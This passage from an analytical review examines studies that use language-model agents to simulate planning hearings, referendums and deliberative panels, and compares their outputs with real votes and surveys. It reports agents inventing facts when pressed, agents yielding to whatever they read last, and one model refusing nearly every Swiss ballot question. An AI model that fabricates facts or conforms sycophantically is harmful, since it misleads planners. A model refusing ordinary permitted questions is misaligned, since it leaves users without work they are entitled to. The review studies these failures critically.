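Gao and colleagues briefed their agents differently. The site was 14 acres around the Volpe building, a federal transport centre that the government had agreed to hand over to MIT. For the simulation, the researchers invented two proposals, low-income housing or a shopping mall, and said the budget allowed only one. An agent playing the government opened the discussion by setting out the problem, the two options and the pros and cons of each. This made the choice clear, but it makes the transcript hard to use for finding new arguments. If the brief already mentions strain on public services, an agent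 that raises it has not found a new objection. Staff who want new objections should leave the pros and cons out of the brief, or at least remove from the results every point the brief contained.

Agents will also make up facts they lack. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people discussed a greening project with planning agents that had a fixed set of facts. People asked about things that official leaflets rarely cover, such as who would collect the leaves, and one remarked that city trees often fail because their roots don't take. In one conversation, a participant kept pressing until the agent went beyond its facts. That was only one conversation, but a person might notice an invented answer, while another agent may simply build on it. The city should number the facts in the brief and have agents cite the number of each fact they rely on, which makes unsupported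 claims easier to spot.

### Speaking order and the fishbowl

When people hold a fishbowl discussion, a few sit in an inner circle and talk while the others listen, and then some of them change places. Zhou and Jin adapted this so that 1,000 agents could take part:

1. The planner agent received a coloured map and a written description of it, and gave each of 42 vacant areas one of eight uses, such as school, clinic, office or park. It had to meet minimum numbers, for example six schools and two hospitals in Huilongguan.
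2. The program drew 50 residents from in or near one of the district's four communities and asked each for an opinion in under 100 words.
3. It condensed the 50 answers into a summary and passed this to the other residents.
4. Another 50 spoke, this time with the summary in front of them. After three rounds the planner revised that community's areas, and the process moved on to the next community.

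The agents interacted less than people do in a fishbowl discussion, because the 50 speakers in a round answered separately and learned of each other's views only through the summary. Three rounds of 50 speakers in each of four communities allow at most 600 turns per district, so at least 400 of the 1,000 agents never spoke.

In one published exchange, an agent seems to give way too easily. It plays a 40-year-old woman who needs a school, a clinic and a recreation area. There is no clinic within 500 metres of her home, yet in the first round she says she is satisfied. She then reads in the summary that another resident wants a clinic in Area 3 and a recreation area in Area 9, and in the second round she asks for both, "to support the requests of my neighbors". Zhou and Jin see in such exchanges how a minority view can win a hearing. But Area 3 is too far away to be on her list of nearby areas,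 so the clinic would be out of her range. The recreation area would replace the park closest to her home, and she already had a recreation area nearby. A real neighbour might be this obliging, but a planner who sees many such reversals should suspect that the agents are agreeing with whatever they read last.

Zhou and Jin needed summaries because the models of 2024 could process only a limited amount of text. If 150 speakers had each read a full transcript of 100-word speeches instead, they would have read about 1.5 million tokens per community, by the earlier formula. That would cost about $7 at Claude Opus 4.5's launch price, so a city can now afford to let the agents read one another's full speeches.

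In Gao and colleagues' simulation with eight agents, the government agent sent each speech to all the others and, when everyone had spoken, asked for a score from 0 to 10 on each proposal. In a single round like this, the first speaker has no speeches to respond to, while the last has read seven. Shuffling the order between runs, as Jang and colleagues did, helps show whether the outcome depends on who speaks first.

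### The planner's revision and the record

In Zhou and Jin's system, a planner agent turned the discussion into a new draft. It could refuse requests but had to give a reason for each area. Some residents wanted a school in Area 19, but the planner put a clinic there, reasoning that a hospital stood nearby and a clinic would offer more local care. It then refused a clinic in Area 20 because Area 19 now had one. A reader can follow these decisions and disagree with them. However, the summary for this community, in the north-east, still includes the requests for Areas 3 and 9, which are in the south-west, and this error is easy to miss.

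Another system from the same month, *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024), gave each of four sub-communities its own planner agent. One agent turned an area into a school because its part of the district had none and parents had often asked for one. Local planners are more aware of residents' complaints, but four of them could each build a school when the district needs only two.

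*LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) has simulated residents try out a plan before they comment on it. The agents make daily trips through the district, and after each trip they comment on the origin, the destination and the journey. The program files these comments by location. A planner agent picks a cluster of areas with problems, looks at the comments and the map, tries a change, and keeps or reverses it depending on the scores. The residents then make trips through the new version, and the cycle repeats. In one test, the researchers kept the comments' wording but randomly assigned them to the wrong areas, and the resulting plans were worse. A city could conclude that objections should reach the planner with their locations attached, since a complaint about parking is much more useful if it names the street.

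The record should let someone else trace an objection from the agent that raised it to the change it caused, or to the reason the planner gave for refusing it. It should therefore include the personas, the brief, the model's name and settings, and every speech and version of the plan from every run. An average can hide a run in which the discussion took an unexpected turn, and that run may be the most useful for finding objections. Zhou and Jin reduced chance variation by setting the model's randomness setting to zero and averaging five runs with different random draws. Gao and colleagues left the setting at its default and ran each version three times. They report that most agents' scores varied less between runs as the personas became more detailed, but three runs are too few to measure variation well.

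### What the discussion improved

Zhou and Jin compared their plans with six alternatives, including a random plan, designs by a team of eight professional planners from the UK and China, and a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Their service measure is the average share of five basic services within 500 metres of an agent's home, and ecology is the share of agents living within 300 metres of a park or open space. For satisfaction, each agent *m* first lists the three to five land uses it needs most, *J<sub>m</sub>*. Its score is the share of those within 500 metres:

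$$S_m=\frac{1}{|J_m|}\sum_{j\in J_m}\mathbf{1}\left[d(m,j)<500\right]$$

where *d(m, j)* is the distance in metres from home to the nearest area of type *j*. The woman in the example has a school and a recreation area in range but no clinic, so she scores two-thirds.

| Plan | Huilongguan: service | Ecology | Satisfaction | Dahongmen: service | Ecology | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
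| Professional planners | 0.756 | 0.468 | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.527 | 0.631 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.773 | 0.747 | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.880 | 0.566 |
| Agent discussion | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.778 |

The discussion produced the highest satisfaction in both districts. It also clearly beat the professionals on ecology, but only matched them on service in Huilongguan. When Zhou and Jin had agents state their opinions without discussing them, satisfaction and a similar score for disadvantaged groups fell by 4.1 to 6.3%. Giving every resident the same one-line persona lowered them by 4.7 to 8.0%. Going from one round to three raised satisfaction in Huilongguan from 0.738 to 0.787, and a fourth round added nothing. But each extra round also added 50 speakers, so some of that gain may come from hearing more agents rather than from longer discussion.

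Gao and colleagues make a larger claim, that communication improved the agents' collective reasoning, on much thinner evidence. All three of their eight-agent set-ups allowed communication. For the comparison without it, they gave the student persona to a single agent, asked for its opinion, and compared its answer with what the student said in the group. Alone, the student favoured low-income housing because it would support economic diversity and might reduce homelessness. In the group, the student made the same choice, but added that the housing could enrich the local pool of talent and that a mall might bring in tax revenue. The researchers judged the second answer richer and more inclusive, but they had no independent raters, no score for quality and no discussion among real people to compare it with. The comparison shows only that one agent used the extra text it had in the group. To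 test collective reasoning, they would have needed all eight agents in both conditions, the same number of turns, and judges who did not know which condition they were judging.

The votes are more informative about how such agents behave. Most agents gave housing high scores and the mall low ones. As the researchers added interview material and demographic details to the personas, support for housing rose among all the agents except the student and the local business. It rose even for the developer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the arguments for housing had persuaded the others, but they also complain that the agents held few strong opinions, cared a great deal about one another's demands despite being told not to, and seemed to have a built-in moral standard. The student agent fits this description, because it mentioned its fear of the nearby square both times but set the concern aside.

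The simulation also left out lobbying. A former Boston planning director had told the researchers that the proposal's backers lobby officials between the hearings and the vote. The simulated agents speak once in public and then vote, so the simulation can't show what that lobbying would change.

### Plans judged by the models that helped make them

Zhou and Jin's satisfaction score measures whether the planner gave the agents what they had asked for. The agents' lists of needs were part of their personas, so the same lists shaped the discussion, and through it the plan, and were then used to score the plan. The other methods didn't use the residents' needs. This is a reasonable engineering test, since it shows that requests are carried through the summaries and the planner into the plan, but it provides little evidence about whether the people of Huilongguan want those things. In Dahongmen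 the random plan scored about 0.69 for satisfaction, well above the professional planners. Random assignment scatters every land use across the district, so most homes are near most uses, and the score doesn't consider whether a school is beside a main road.

Zhou and Jin's method did less well when Ni and colleagues tried it on two other districts, in Beijing and Berlin. On the same kind of satisfaction score, it was slightly below reinforcement learning in Beijing (0.524 against 0.529) and well below it in Berlin (0.339 against 0.394), where even random changes scored 0.345. The method's advantage seems to depend on the setting, but this doesn't overturn the original result because the districts and simulated residents were different.

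Ni and colleagues also asked their agents to rate life in each plan from 1 to 5 after living in it. Over three cycles of their method in Beijing, the score based on stated needs more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.80, but the rating for living there rose only from 2.57 to 2.69. The rating rose more in Berlin, from 2.57 to 3.12. Both measures come from simulated residents, and in Beijing they would lead a city to quite different conclusions. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on the language models used and propose calibrating the ratings against real surveys.

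*Intelli-Planner*, by Yong and colleagues, has a more circular design, because it uses GPT-3.5 both to guide the plans and to rate them. The model sets targets for the district, such as the amount of parkland, and suggests uses for each area to a reinforcement-learning program, which becomes more likely to choose them. It also plays the resident, the developer and the government, who rate the plan from poor to very good. Their average rating is one of the five scores that the program learns to maximise. These simulated stakeholders rate the finished plans above every alternative tested, at 0.740 in Beijing, 0.754 in Chicago and 0.734 in Madrid, but a program trained on their ratings ought to score well with them.

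The Beijing neighbourhood as it stands scored 0.506, only slightly above the 0.494 for a random plan. The simpler explanation is that the prompts give the stakeholders the targets and ask whether the proportions of land uses are right, so a neighbourhood that people built with other aims gets low marks for missing targets that GPT-3.5 has just set. The alternative is that the present layout really is no better than a random one for the people who live there.

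Yong and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's on 50 samples. The model matched planning professors 84% of the time and ordinary residents 86% of the time. This strong agreement is evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary. But the researchers say they asked people whether they endorsed the reasoning behind the model's statements. People who are shown a plausible reason may well accept it, even if they would have raised something else unprompted. The participants were also judging how well the model played a role, which is easier than predicting what the residents of one Beijing neighbourhood would say about losing their shops.

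Using a different company's model as the judge would help a little, but models are trained on much of the same text and may share biases. A more useful check is to give the judges a plan that staff have deliberately spoiled, for example by moving every clinic to one corner of the district. If the marks barely change, staff can ignore them. Staff can also take the needs that a plan has to meet from a survey of real residents that was not given to the planner agent or used in the discussion. Comparing the simulated discussion with a human one takes more work and needs a separate test.

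### People taking part beside the agents

Some newer designs bring people into the session. Zhou and Jin had already suggested replacing the planner or some of the residents with humans. *Mediators* (Gao, 2025), an MIT thesis by the first author of the Kendall Square study, turns urban decision-making into a board game on a physical table, where players weigh short-term interests against the city's long-term resilience. The agents can play each other to show possible outcomes, or people can play with them. Language models negotiate and can look up background material, while reinforcement learning trains the agents' strategies. This training might reduce the agents' tendency to give in, because conceding can lower their score. However, the game's designer has to decide what each party is trying to win, and a real homeowner may want something else.

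Unlike most such systems, *CoDesignAI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has real people as participants and uses agents as the facilitator and, if the participants want them, a planner and an urban designer. The group picks a real street from Google Street View and types in ideas. The facilitator waits until everyone has contributed before it sums up the round. This stops the fastest typist from setting the agenda, but one person who stops responding could hold up the whole group. The program then turns the discussion into a short list of changes and edits the street image to show them. In the published demonstration, one resident asks for trash containers on the street in place of bags piled on the sidewalk, and another asks for wooden benches and planters. Zhang and colleagues present the system as a prototype and have not yet piloted it with a community.

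When real residents take part, they speak for themselves, but a model still determines what the group has said. The facilitator's instructions are to look for common ground or a compromise when ideas conflict. A second set of instructions, for turning the chat into changes to the image, requires four to six short commands that begin with verbs such as "add" or "plant", and excludes anything about policy, cost or governance. If a resident asks who will pay to look after the planters, that objection can't appear in the image, even though it is a good one. Participants can edit the list of commands before the program draws anything, and they can download the whole chat afterwards. A planner would have to read the chat to find out what people objected to.

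## Simulated votes compared with real votes

Many simulated discussions end in a vote because a vote turns a long transcript into a result that staff can use. Each agent has to choose an option, even if it may have only half-conceded points in the discussion, and staff can compare the totals across drafts and runs. But the winner depends on the counting rule as well as the agents' preferences, and only a comparison with real ballots can show whether agents vote as residents do.

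### Three ways to count the same ballots

In plurality voting, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. In approval voting, voters mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the options. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the option with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to that voter's next choice. This continues until one option has a majority.

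Suppose 100 agents vote on the rules for a residential district. Option A still allows only single-family houses, B allows duplexes, and C allows small apartment buildings.

| Ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins under plurality voting, with 40 votes. Under instant runoff, B is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and its ballots go to C, which then beats A by 60 to 40. Yet B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 in head-to-head votes. B also wins under approval voting if every agent approves its top two options. If A's supporters approve only A while the other agents still approve two, B and C tie at 60.

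Now suppose that six people whose agents put C first really prefer B to C. Correcting their ballots leaves C with 29 first choices and B with 31. C is therefore eliminated instead of B, and B wins by 60 to 40. The simulation had 94 of the 100 ballots exactly right but still produced the wrong winner. A would have won under plurality either way. Staff can recount the agents' ballots under several rules at no cost, and work out the smallest number that would have to change to produce a different winner. If only six would have to change, they should report a close contest.

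### A simulated transit referendum in Chicago and Houston

Transport planners often use a mathematical model to find the policy with the best predicted results, but the public then rejects it. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, tried to anticipate the public's reaction with a simulated referendum. They set three possible levels for each of three charges, which gave 27 proposals. The transit fare could be $0.75, $1.25 or $1.75, the sales tax that funds transit could be 0.5, 1 or 1.5%, and the fee for drivers could be $0, $0.50 or $1 per trip. Each of Chicago's 77 community areas and Houston's 88 "super neighborhoods" had its own agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

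Each agent received the expected travel times and costs under every proposal. It was told to consider its community's disposable income, non-essential spending and access to work, shops and healthcare, and then to vote in the community's interest. The agents voted without talking to one another, so this was a poll without deliberation. They used three types of ballot: approving exactly five proposals, approving any number, or ranking five for an instant runoff.

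GPT-4o's Chicago agents picked the same winner with all three ballots. The table shows the winners over ten rounds of ranked voting.

| City and information | Model | Winning sales tax, fare and driver fee (rounds won) |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, community name only | GPT-4o | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (10) |
| Chicago, community name only | Claude 3.5 | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 (6); 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (4) |
| Chicago, with local data | GPT-4o | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (8); 1%, $0.75, $1 (2) |
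| Chicago, with local data | Claude 3.5 | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 (8); 0.5%, $1.25, $0.50 (2) |
| Houston, community name only | GPT-4o | 0.5%, $0.75, $1 (10) |

The same proposal won all ten rounds with GPT-4o, so a city that had used only that model might have felt sure of the result. With Claude, a different proposal won most rounds. Yan and colleagues had set both models' randomness to zero, so the ten rounds were nearly copies of one another and reveal little about how uncertain the result is. Claude's votes were also more spread out. By the researchers' measure, they were about as dispersed as if 16 proposals had been equally popular, compared with 7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote upbeat explanations for every community, while nearly a third of Claude's were neutral or negative. The researchers suspect that this difference in tone affected the votes but didn't test it.

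Yan and colleagues compared the winners with the results of an optimisation model of a simplified city where travellers choose between bus and car. In the model, the greatest total benefit in Chicago came from a 1.5% tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee. Raising the driver fee to $1 was best for the worst-off traveller. In Houston, the combination with the $1 fee was best on both measures. The agents mostly agreed with the low fare but consistently wanted lower taxes. Yan and colleagues conclude that, taxes aside, the agents' priorities were broadly similar to those implied by the model's results.

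The simulation's agreement with the model is not evidence that it would agree with voters. The study responded to the complaint that such models produce policy recommendations the public won't accept, so a simulation that matched the model perfectly might have reproduced the problem. The test was also easy to pass because, by the figures in the study's appendix, 16 of the 27 proposals would give Chicago at least half of the largest possible gain in total benefit over its current policy. In addition, the agents had received their travel times from the same model.

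The wording of the prompt may explain some of the aversion to taxes. The prompt gave the sales tax as a yearly cost ($200 at 1% for someone who spends $20,000) but the driver fee only per trip. At 50 cents a trip, a person who drives to work and back 250 days a year would pay $250. The prompt also mentioned that driver fees might reduce congestion and emissions. Real voters may well dislike taxes, but researchers would have to rerun the vote with all three charges stated as yearly costs to find out whether the agents do. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine framing.

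The Houston result is the hardest to believe. Only about 4% of travel there is by transit, yet the agents chose the highest driver fee in every round. The researchers suggest that the agents may be sensitive to local politics, because the Houston agents also wanted lower taxes than the Chicago agents did. But people who drive almost everywhere could be expected to resist paying a dollar a trip, and no residents voted on these proposals.

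### Elections and referendums

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) compared models' predictions with the votes Americans reported in surveys about three presidential elections. The samples included 3,793 people for 2012, 1,978 for 2016 and 5,141 for 2020, all of whom said they had voted for one of the two main candidates. The models predicted each person's vote from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were each right about 85% of the time.

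At 85% accuracy, Claude got nearly 800 of the 5,141 votes wrong. Many of the mistakes cancelled out overall, so its estimate of Biden's share was only about three points too low, but they didn't cancel out within groups. Across the three elections, Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrat by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points, which made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. It also overestimated Republican support among people with no more than a high school education by 4.7 to 10.8 points. A council that relied on such a simulation would greatly overestimate how divided its residents are by gender and education.

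Repeated runs don't fix this kind of error. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so taking the majority answer repeated the mistake. Qi and colleagues had more success removing details from the profile. Removing gender cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, and removing education cut its largest education error by 64%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But removing race moved Claude's estimate of Black voters' Democratic share from within a point of the true figure to 18.5 points too low. Adding an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community also backfired, doubling the error for Native American respondents in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although there were only 89 of them. Checking against real votes seems to be the only way to know which details belong in a persona.

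These conditions were favourable because the two candidates were well known, the models were given the voters' ideology, and the elections were over before the models existed. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that, for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, GPT-4o models given profiles from a survey panel had average errors in the same range as polls taken late that summer. These models also had the advantage of hindsight, while the pollsters were working before the election. A three-point error wouldn't have hidden Lakewood's 62% majority for repeal, but it could give the wrong winner in a 52 to 48 vote.

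Swiss national votes are closer to a zoning referendum, because citizens vote on specific proposals and the government sends them a booklet about each one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models, without personas, the booklets for 48 national votes held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no. One model refused nearly every question. The other eight matched the national outcome in between 60.4% (Grok 4.20) and 97.9% (GPT-5.4) of votes. When the winning side had 55% or less, they matched it in between 38.5% and 92.3% of votes.

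Grok's 60.4% score is less informative than it looks, because it voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals. Always guessing no would have scored between 54 and 67%. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals almost equally, so Barmettler attributes the pattern to an aversion to change. A simulated hearing with such a model might predict defeat for any new zoning code. That prediction would have been right in Lakewood, but because of the model's bias rather than any foresight. Mistral's model also voted no most of the time in German. In Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, it refused many of the questions but voted yes in 82% of the answers it gave.

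GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may be largely due to memorisation, since news of the results was probably in its training data. Barmettler found no statistically significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each, and one model's accuracy fell from 75% to 62.5%. On a questionnaire about general policy, the models' answers were closest to those of left-wing parties, but on the actual proposals most of the models moved to the centre. A city therefore can't infer from a published test of a model's political leanings how its agents will treat a zoning code.

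### Participatory budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Ballots can list dozens of projects, so votes are harder to predict than a choice between two candidates. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which 180 students in Zurich had chosen among 24 imaginary projects. Given a student's stated interests and home district, GPT-4 matched roughly two of the student's five picks. GPT-4's combined votes were closer to the students' combined votes, ranking about three-quarters of all pairs of projects in the same order.

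The agents followed their personas too closely. The students gave about half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, and GPT-4's agents gave a larger share. When the students could approve as many projects as they liked, they approved from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about 5. Reversing the order of the list also changed which projects did well, even though each agent gave convincing reasons for its choices. Shuffling the ballot remains an easy way to check newer models for this order effect.

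In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) compared simulated ballots with real ones, including ballots from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend public money. They measured agreement between each person's ballot and the simulated one by comparing how the two ordered pairs of options. Agreement averaged only 5.7% for the Aarau ballots, against 84.5% for American presidential votes. The real and simulated lists of winning projects agreed much better, especially under equal shares, the rule Aarau used. This rule divides the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter supported. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) recommends such rules as a safeguard against errors in AI-estimated ballots.

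But this stability comes largely from the voting rule. Equal shares funds many cheap projects that need little support, and in Aarau 84% of the winners stayed the same even when Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of the voters. Predicting the winners correctly is therefore weak evidence that the agents voted like people.

A city with a record of earlier votes may not need personas to predict new ones. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025) predicted the votes for each project in six budget ballots in Toulouse, Wroclaw and Warsaw. A model asked only to pick the popular projects did little better than chance. When given the results of similar projects from the city's previous ballot, Mistral Large 3 put between 70 and 78% of pairs of projects in the right order. That is about as good as the simulated Zurich students, though the ballots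 were too different for a direct comparison.

A shortlist based on these predictions for Toulouse in 2024 would have needed at least 140 of the 183 projects to include all 72 winners. Zambrano and colleagues want such predictions to help staff sort proposals, with voters still making the final decision. They also warn that the method favours projects like those that won before. Few cities will have a comparable series of past votes on zoning codes from which to make predictions.

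### Predicting a citizen's vote from that citizen's own data

Agents modelled on individual citizens should have an advantage over agents modelled on a type. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested the idea with 267 volunteers who had compared pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the profiles and choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from their politics, age, education, sex and location. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

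The models did more than match people to parties. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's policies and a rival's, predicting that they would always choose Lula's was right 71% of the time, while every model reached at least 80%. When both policies came from the same candidate's programme, so party loyalty couldn't help predict the choice, accuracy was still between 65 and 77%. This matters for planning because neighbours who vote for the same party can disagree about parking. The predictions were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. Some models also changed more than 30% of their answers when the order of the two policies was reversed.

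A person's earlier choices were more useful for prediction than a profile. Models that saw some of a volunteer's choices and filled in the rest came closer to the whole group's ranking of policies than models that predicted new people's choices from demographics. In Aarau, too, agreement fell by 18.1% when voters' statements about types of project were removed, but by only 3.5% when their political interests were removed. Lakewood would probably have learned more from asking residents about duplexes and parking than from recording their age and party, but it would then already have done the survey that the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

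Gudiño-Rosero also shows how predictions might extend a small survey. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the figure to about 75%. Because everyone in the group had chosen to take part, however, the method filled gaps in data on the volunteers' views rather than those of Brazilians in general.

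### What a vote does besides revealing preferences

Lakewood's referendum showed what voters wanted and also repealed four ordinances. The council couldn't repeat it with a different sample or set the result aside as one run among many, as it could with a simulated vote. Real voters also have to live with the result, whereas no agent in the Chicago simulation would have paid the sales tax. That stake gives at least some voters a reason to read the proposal before they decide.

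A referendum gives each voter equal power, while the organiser of a simulation decides how much each group counts. Yan and colleagues gave every community area in Chicago one vote, whatever its population. An organiser could match the number of agents to the population, but that would not account for which residents choose to vote. In Lakewood, about a third of registered voters did so.

Officials and rival campaigns can check a real count by comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, and they can demand a recount if the result is close. A city can also publish its simulated ballots for anyone to count, but someone would still need to check how the model filled in each ballot for a person who never saw it. Letting citizens appoint their own agents might answer some of this objection, but none of the agents in these studies were appointed that way.

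## Testing a simulated discussion against a real one

Comparisons with real votes mostly test one answer from each agent, but the outcome of a discussion also depends on how the agents influence one another. Jang and colleagues require a population simulation to reproduce both people's starting opinions and their influence on each other. They test the two separately because a simulation can get one right and the other wrong. For example, agents might start with accurate opinions but ignore one another.

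In real groups, people's opinions do seem to respond to what others say. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses small-group discussions across 460 combinations of a room and an agenda item. Where the speakers' average support for a proposal was one point higher on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's average opinion shifted 1.6 points further in that direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who had said nothing about the item, the shift was still 1.19 points. These associations don't prove that the speeches caused the change, but they are what one would expect if people listen to each other.

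### The opinions of 640 Korean personas

Jang and colleagues first tested the agents' opinions before any discussion. They used 640 ready-made profiles of fictional South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. Each agent chose between two positions on eight policy questions, and the researchers compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 and 2,800 people. One question was how housing policy should encourage births. 98% of the agents chose looser income limits on housing loans over more priority for young families in new housing, compared with 53% of survey respondents.

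These figures are for GPT-6-sol, the study's main model. Its answers differed from the survey's by an average of 29 percentage points when compared group by group (men, graduates, people in their twenties and so on). The averages for all six models were between 21 and 30 points.

A planning body may care more about which groups disagree than about the totals. In 110 comparisons between groups, the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than the other. GPT-6-sol's agents got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10, which is no better than chance. For example, only 32% of agents aged 60 and over wanted stronger penalties for environmental offences, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people of that age, 53% did, a slightly higher share than among people under 30.

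The agents within a group were also too alike. Jang and colleagues repeated part of the test with the original questionnaire, which asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. Including more retired homeowners in a simulated hearing may therefore add very few new opinions.

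Longer biographies didn't bring the agents' answers closer to the survey's. With no persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the survey's. Giving each agent a sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, and with the full life story added, it was 31. Studies of simulated surveys on other topics have had better results, but a city can't assume that adding detail to a persona will make its answers more accurate.

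### Agents that change sides on their own

Jang and colleagues then had the agents discuss the questions in rooms of six, with three on each side at the start. Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides in their private answers over the three rounds. On six of the seven questions testable this way, the even split turned into a clear majority. The transcripts also looked like good deliberation. Agents answered one another's points more often in each round, and by the end each had given about four distinct reasons, up from two in its first speech. A planner reading these transcripts would probably conclude that the agents had persuaded one another.

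To check whether other agents' arguments caused the changes of side, the researchers ran the same agents in monologues. Each agent spoke for three rounds and answered the same private questions, but saw only its own earlier speeches. If the arguments were the cause, most of the changes should have disappeared. Instead, 39 to 44% of agents changed sides in the monologues, depending on the model, compared with 41 to 50% in the discussions. Final positions were also nearly the same. On a question about climate policy, an average of 5.95 of GPT-6-sol's six agents favoured flood and heat defences over renewable energy after a discussion, and all six did after monologues.

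How the researchers filled the rooms helps explain this. In the survey, 97% of GPT-6-sol's agents had preferred the flood and heat defences, so each balanced room needed three of the few who hadn't. By the end, nearly all of those few had switched to the defences, whether they spoke with other agents or alone. Asking the agents the same question again without any speeches changed 16% of answers but left the rooms close to evenly split. The agents' own speeches therefore seem to move them towards the position the model usually takes. Jang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents persuade themselves, try to be consistent with what they have already written, or respond to the prompt in some other way.

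The other agents did have some effect. Let *D* be the number of agents in a room who support a position after a discussion, *M* the number after sealed monologues, and *M′* the number after a second run of the same monologues. The effect of hearing others, beyond ordinary variation between runs, is then

$$|D-M|-|M-M'|$$

Averaged over rooms, this was 0.32 agents out of six for GPT-6-sol and between 0.18 and 0.59 for the six models. So hearing others changed how individual rooms ended, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out in five of the six models. A forecast of a city's opinion depends on the average, which the discussion hardly affected.

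One sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect on whether an agent changed sides than the other five agents did. When the researchers added a line to the first round reminding each agent which side it had chosen, the share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol and to between 1 and 15% in the other models. Hiding an agent's own speeches from it before the private question made many agents change sides again. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore make the agents converge or keep them from changing sides, and either result could be mistaken for a finding about the public.

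Respectful discussion and changed minds don't show that agents have influenced one another. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade the discussions. Rooms where a restated or argued position had kept every agent on its side scored higher for respect than rooms where agents changed position (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). Agents in the rooms where no one changed sides also responded to one another slightly more, and they gave reasons for both sides more often. The sealed monologues scored at least as well as the discussions for respect, quality of reasons and concern for the common good. The grades are rough, since two human annotators agreed only weakly on the quality of reasons. Still, no measure of transcript quality separated the rooms with real exchange from those without it.

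Researchers noticed the drift towards a model's usual position early on. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, staged debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and an agent with no persona, whose answers they took to be the model's own. The partisans gradually moved towards the position of the agent with no persona, even when it took no part in the debate. Those models are obsolete, but much newer ones can behave similarly. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, all six agents, running on GPT-6-luna, started out preferring a better school curriculum to more support for childcare, and all six ended up preferring the childcare support.

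*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that groups of agents from some model families end outside the range of opinions they began with, which couldn't happen if they only averaged one another's opinions. Real groups don't simply average either. In group polarisation, which *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tries to reproduce, discussion pushes people further in the direction they already favoured. But the GPT-6-luna agents moved in the direction opposite to the one they had all favoured.

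### The Shin-Kori panel and its simulated counterpart

Jang and colleagues compared their simulated discussion with a real one, the 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors. The South Korean government had suspended construction, and a commission asked a panel of citizens whether to resume it. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the commission interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and randomly selected 500. The panel heard lectures from opposing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups. Members also received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side and met for a final session from 13 to 15 October, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation. Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that 59.5% of the 471 members who took part to the end voted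 to resume construction.

Jang and colleagues used the panel's surveys, counting only people who chose a side. Support for resuming construction was 57.0% before the panel received any information, 59.3% after the study materials and presentations, and 59.2% after the final session. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. Each profile listed the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question for three rounds in 83 rooms of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

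| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
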